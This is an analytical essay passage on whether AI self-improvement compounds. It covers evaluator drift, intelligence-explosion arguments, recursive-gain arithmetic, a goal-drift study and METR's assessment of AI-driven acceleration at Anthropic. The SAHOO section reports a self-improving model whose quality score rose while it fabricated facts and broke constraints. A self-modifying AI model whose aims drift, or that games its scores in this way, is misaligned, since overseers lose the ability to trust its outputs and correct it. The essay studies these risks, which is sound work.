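### Judging a new criterion by the old one

Koch calls the difficulty of getting an agent to revise a wrong criterion the evaluative lock. If the old criterion approves the new one, the revision still rests on the old criterion. If some other standard approves it, that standard has to be stated, which raises the question of what justifies it.

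Suppose the mathematics agent judges changes by the share of final answers that are right, and is considering switching to the share of solutions with sound reasoning. It trains a copy of itself on the new criterion and compares the two.

| Version | Final answers right | Solutions with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Present agent | 90% | 70% |
| Copy trained for sound reasoning | 88% | 85% |

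The old criterion favours the present agent, and the new one favours the copy. More results would make the percentages more precise but would not settle which criterion to use.

Koch describes three ways a criterion might change. An agent's surroundings can reshape it without any explicit decision. A person can commit to an experience, such as becoming a parent, knowing that it will alter her preferences in ways she can't predict. An artificial agent can test a change on an isolated copy, as in the example, and judge the result by its present criterion. None of these lets an agent judge a criterion without relying on some criterion.

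An agent can sometimes correct a bad criterion. Koch observes that people probably have several criteria, which can conflict. The mathematics agent might also care about how well its methods work on harder problems. If the copy did better on those, the agent would have a reason to give more weight to sound reasoning while keeping its other standards. It would still need some way to weigh the standards against one another, but it could revise that later. This process could correct many errors, though it might miss one that affected all the standards at once.

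Gradual revision is risky because each change can meet the criterion in force at the time, yet the final agent can fail the original criterion. Gong and colleagues use the term "evaluator drift" for changes in the standards for judging updates. They warn that revising an evaluator on outputs it has already selected can reinforce its blind spots, much as a model that scores its own answers can become more lenient. To detect drift, designers could keep a copy of the original evaluator and apply it to every later version. That copy would also reject genuine corrections to the criterion, so someone would have to decide which rejections to overrule.

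## Does self-improvement compound?

An agent that reliably rejects harmful changes can still run out of useful ones. Suppose the mathematics agent rewrites the procedure that revises its prompt, and the new procedure finds an improvement that the old one would have missed. That improvement might lead to a larger one, or successive improvements might shrink until none are worth making.

### The argument for an intelligence explosion

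I. J. Good's argument of 1965 concerned a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The philosopher David Chalmers developed the argument in *The Singularity* (2010) and considered what might prevent the explosion. It rests on four claims:

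1. The system can improve itself.
2. A better system is a better improver.
3. The returns to improvement do not fall too fast.
4. No outside limit stops the process first.

A system can be very capable without being able to improve itself. Physicists, for instance, can't redesign their own brains. Chalmers argues that whether a capable system can improve itself depends on how it was made. If its makers used a method that can be extended, for example by training a larger network, then a system as capable as its makers could extend the method too. But it would also need access to their computers and data.

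The economist Robin Hanson doubts that any single system could do this quickly. He thinks capability consists mostly of a large stock of tools and knowledge, which many people build in small steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who debated him in 2008, argues that a few changes in design may matter more, because human brains are only about four times as large as chimpanzee brains and have much the same general design, yet people are better at almost everything intellectual. Hanson attributes much of that difference to culture, which lets people build on each other's discoveries. If he is right, an agent working alone would lack much of what made people so good at improving things.

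Good's machine is a better improver almost by definition, because it is better at everything, but an agent that improves only at counting problems won't necessarily become a better improver. David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), adds that large increases in a system's resources often bring small increases in performance. In chess, for example, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly steady growth in players' ratings. But every 400 rating points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so steady growth in ratings is exponential growth in those odds. This makes chess weaker evidence against compounding than it first appears.

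Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. He cites research by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that doubling the density of transistors on a computer chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Yudkowsky had earlier pointed out that chip engineers' brains do not get faster when chips do. The industry's history shows how progress slows when the researchers stay much the same, but not what would happen if every advance also improved them. Improving the researchers would help only if they improved faster than the problems got harder.

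Limits outside the agent can also slow self-improvement from the start. Suppose the mathematics agent spends four days looking for each change to itself and six days testing it. If it learns to find changes ten times as fast, a round takes 6.4 days instead of 10, and even an instant search would leave the six days of testing. Chalmers accepts that intelligence may have limits but sees little reason to expect them just above the human level. This is a good reply to the objection that the laws of physics limit intelligence, but slow testing can hold back an agent at any level of intelligence.

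### How much each change must bring

A simple calculation shows how fast is "too fast" for returns to fall. Recursive gain, written k here, is how much further improvement one unit of improvement brings about. If the agent's first change adds 10 units of capability, and each change adds k times as much as the one before, the total is

10 + 10k + 10k² + … = 10/(1 − k),

as long as k is below 1. If k is 1 or more, the total has no limit while k holds.

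| k | Total after 3 changes | After 10 changes | After 25 changes | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 27 | 65 | 93 | 100 |
| 1 | 30 | 100 | 250 | None |
| 1.1 | 33 | 159 | 983 | None |

After three changes, an agent with a k of 1.1 is only six units ahead of one with a k of 0.9. Random variation between runs could easily hide a difference that small, even though the agent with the lower k will level off near 100 and the other will keep accelerating.

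An agent's k can also start above 1 and then fall below it. Suppose the second change adds 1.2 times as much as the first, the third adds 1.1 times as much as the second, and the ratio keeps falling by 0.1. The first four gains are 10, 12, 13.2 and 13.2, which could look like the start of an explosion. Then the gains shrink, and the total stops at about 84. An agent with a constant k of 0.9 never accelerates but ends up gaining more. Early gains are therefore a poor guide to later ones. The hyperagents, for example, improved quickly and then levelled off within a few hundred rounds.

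The value of k also depends on the unit of capability. Suppose an agent halves its errors with every change, so that its error rate falls from 40% to 20%, 10% and 5%. In percentage points, it gains 20, 10 and 5, so k is 0.5 and its improvement appears to be slowing. If each halving counts as one unit, every change adds the same amount, so k is 1 and the improvement appears steady.

Smaller gains also take more testing to verify. Suppose k is 0.5 and successive changes raise the agent's accuracy by 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25 percentage points. With the statistical test from the previous section and a 5% chance of error, confirming them takes about 600, 2,400, 9,600 and 38,300 problems. Three quarters of the testing goes to the last 1.25 points. If testing uses the same limited resources as the agent's other work, the agent may do better to stop improving itself while useful changes remain.

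### Difficulty and delay

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds difficulty and delay into a model of AI research. The system can include people and computers as well as AI. Its capability x depends on how cheaply it can complete a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard, on a scale where every halving of the cost counts the same. The speed of progress at time t is

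r × f(x(t)) × e^(Φ(x(t − τ))),

where r is the baseline productivity of the research, f falls as further progress gets harder, and the exponential is the boost from AI's contributions. The boost depends on capability at an earlier time, t − τ, because it takes time to turn a better model into better research.

Whether a small improvement grows or fades depends on the ratio

R = χa/σ.

Here a is how much a small gain in capability could raise research productivity, χ is the share of that benefit that survives evaluation, training and use, and σ is how much harder the same gain makes further progress. Suppose a gain could raise productivity by 6%, half the benefit survives, and progress becomes 2% harder. Then R is 3/2, and the improvement raises productivity by more than enough to offset the added difficulty. If only 30% of the benefit survives, R falls to 0.9 and the effect dies away.

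An agent with plenty of good ideas can therefore still lose a self-amplifying loop if it evaluates them poorly. Burtsev notes that χ does not measure independence from people. A process with efficient human reviewers can have a higher χ than a fully automatic one whose output keeps failing tests.

The baseline r does not appear in R, so a larger budget can double the speed of progress without bringing the system any closer to amplifying its own improvements. Rapid progress therefore doesn't prove that improvement compounds, and progress may still look ordinary in a system that has just crossed the threshold.

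Delay doesn't affect whether R exceeds 1, but it limits how fast an improvement can grow. However productive the research, the growth rate cannot exceed (ln R)/τ, where τ is the delay. With R at 1.5 and a delay of six months, the effect of a small improvement takes at least ten months to double. Cutting the delay to one month reduces that minimum to about seven weeks. If R is 1.1 and the delay is six months, doubling takes at least 3.6 years.

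Burtsev also considers what happens when one approach to research has a limit, which he sets at x = 1. Difficulty grows without bound near the limit, so R eventually falls below 1 even if AI's contributions remain strong. The table shows his results for different values of a, with a delay of six months and a χ that rises from one half toward 1 as capability grows.

| Recursive gain (a) | Does R exceed 1? | Years to x = 0.5 | Years to x = 0.8 |
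|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| 0.5 | No | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | Slightly, for a time | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | For a time | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | For a time | 4.5 | 5.0 |

Burtsev labels the two levels human-level AI and superintelligence. He chose the 24 years to fit surveys of experts, and most of the other values to show different patterns, so the dates are not forecasts. But the table shows that feedback can speed up progress without compounding. At a = 0.5, R never reaches 1, yet the system reaches x = 0.8 about 22 years sooner than it would without feedback. A new approach could move the limit and start another period of amplification.

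Several organisations can together form a self-amplifying system even if none could do so alone. Suppose each unit of improvement at either of two laboratories produces 0.7 units of later progress there and 0.4 units at the other. Each unit then leads to 1.1 units in total, so improvements grow across the pair. This gives some support to Hanson's view that progress depends on many contributors, but it also allows the whole group to accelerate.

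Cunningham and colleagues (2026), whom Burtsev cites, independently found a similar threshold, expressed in terms of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another changes by 1%. Economists can estimate an elasticity for each link in the loop, such as the effect of better AI on the supply of research labour, and then combine the estimates.

### Stable capability and stable aims

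Whether an agent's capability levels off is a separate question from whether its aims stay stable. The mathematics agent could stop getting better at mathematics while its criterion kept shifting from sound reasoning toward persuasive writing. It could also keep improving while its criterion stayed the same. Capability grows without limit only if each gain leads to at least as much further gain, while aims remain stable only if any departure from the original criterion fades.

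Mathematicians call an update a contraction if it always brings two different starting points closer together by at least a fixed proportion. Applying it repeatedly leads to the same end point wherever the process starts. For an agent's aims, a similar condition would be that each round of self-change leaves at most 80% of the earlier drift and adds at most 2 new units. Starting from zero, the drift can then never exceed

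2/(1 − 0.8) = 10 units.

If each round added 2 units of drift and all of it remained, the total could reach 40 units after 20 rounds. If each round also increased the earlier drift by 10%, the total could reach about 115 units.

The condition limits drift only if whatever corrects the drift stays accurate, so it does not protect against evaluator drift. It also does not guarantee any gain in capability, since an agent that never changes anything satisfies it.

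In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tracked both quality and drift as they ran a small language model, Qwen3-8B, through up to 20 improvement cycles on each of 189 tasks. Their Goal Drift Index combines changes in the meaning, vocabulary, structure and statistical distribution of the model's output. They also checked the output against constraints, such as a ban on made-up facts.

| Kind of task | Quality at the start | Quality at the end | Average drift | Violations |
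|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Truthful answers | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |
| School mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |

Average drift rose at first, then settled within three to five cycles, below the researchers' limit of 0.44. But their software stopped any run whose drift passed that limit, which may partly explain this result. The model gained least and broke the most constraints on the truthfulness tasks, where 91 of the 170 violations were fabrications. Its average quality still rose on these tasks, so the score can rise even while the model does what the constraints were meant to prevent.

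The index measures what the model writes, which is only indirect evidence of its goals. When the model corrects a wrong answer, the meaning of its output changes but its goal doesn't. A model with a new goal might also write much the same answers until it met an unusual case. The paper gives two incompatible figures for the share of tasks on which the process converged, 27.5% and 91.5%, so it is weak evidence about how often such a loop converges.

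### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that measures the capabilities of AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including the test scores of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

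Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's main findings. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. More broadly, METR judged that the models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

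The estimate depends on how one analyses the scores. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that different analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR itself warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Either could make the acceleration look larger than it is.

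METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. According to the news outlet CNA, it attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but it called this figure uncertain. If Anthropic's speed has doubled and the 80% estimate is right, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. In late 2025, other causes probably played a large part. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*, explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted.

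Outsiders cannot check most of this reasoning, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defending the removal on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and might help other developers go faster. Even the METR and Anthropic researchers who saw the evidence were very uncertain how to interpret much of it.

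In informal polls, employees using the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR considered these polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers. A large gain for individuals is also compatible with a much smaller one for the company. If AI made people 12 times as fast at 55% of the work and made no difference to the rest, all the work together would get done about twice as fast.

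A doubling of speed also does not establish that improvement compounds. If k is 0.5, each increase is half the last, so speed rises from 1 to 2, then to 2.5 and 2.75, and approaches a limit of 3. If each increase is instead twice the last, speed rises from 1 to 2, then to 4 and 8. METR's figure compares only two periods, so it fits both patterns. To distinguish them, researchers would need to know whether later improvements in AI add more or less speed than earlier ones, with other causes held fixed.

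In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment or see the unredacted report. METR found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, so its assessment does not rule out this outcome. However, METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it was not confident in its conclusion.

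*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the loop into three stages. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Progress speeds up if the strengths of the three stages multiply to more than 1. For example, a doubling of capability might bring two doublings of labour, each doubling of labour 0.4 doublings of effort, and each doubling of all the effort so far 1.5 doublings of capability. The product would be 1.2, so each doubling of capability would come sooner than the last. If a shortage of computers for experiments cut 0.4 to 0.3, the product would be 0.9, and each doubling would take longer than the last.

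Davidson thinks METR's findings make the first stage look much stronger than he had believed. They also count against the view that extra labour helps little without extra compute, because progress sped up while compute growth did not. But compute could still become a bottleneck later, and he considers the evidence inconclusive. Even without compounding, he expects progress to be two to three times as fast once AI research is fully automated.

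Better scores may also overstate how much AI helps with research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overestimate the length of research tasks that AI can complete in practice. From June to October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than those forecasts implied. Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, so his argument doesn't refute METR's estimate, but it does give a reason to doubt that a gain on the index brings an equal gain in the ability to improve AI.

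### From a company to a lone agent

Even if improvement compounds at Anthropic, it may not compound for an agent that revises its own reasoning. Anthropic's researchers use AI mainly as an assistant. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without human help. People still make many of the choices that a lone agent would have to make itself, including which problem to work on and when to doubt a surprisingly good result.

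The company also has resources that the mathematics agent lacks. It can train a new model with more compute and new data, whereas an agent that edits its prompt keeps the same weights. It can run many experiments at once, and it learns from other laboratories. Each training run also tests the model without relying on the model's assessment of itself, while the mathematics agent may have only its own judgment of whether a new way of reasoning is better.

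Faster research also does not imply better metacognition. A model that writes code twice as fast could speed up a company's experiments without becoming better at noticing its own mistakes or deciding how long to think. The benchmark index measures which tasks Anthropic's models can do, so a rise in the index could come from better programming or from better control over the model's own reasoning, and the index cannot show which.

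If a self-editing program with fixed weights levels off, that is equally weak evidence that a company's progress must level off too, because the program might have kept improving if someone had trained its model again.

An experimenter could study a lone agent more directly by saving each version of its improver and testing how much each one improves the same original agent. Suppose four successive versions raise the original agent's accuracy by 10, 14, 16 and 17 percentage points. Each version is a better improver than the one before, but the margin shrinks from 4 points to 2 to 1. If that pattern continued, no later version would raise the original agent's accuracy by more than 18 points.
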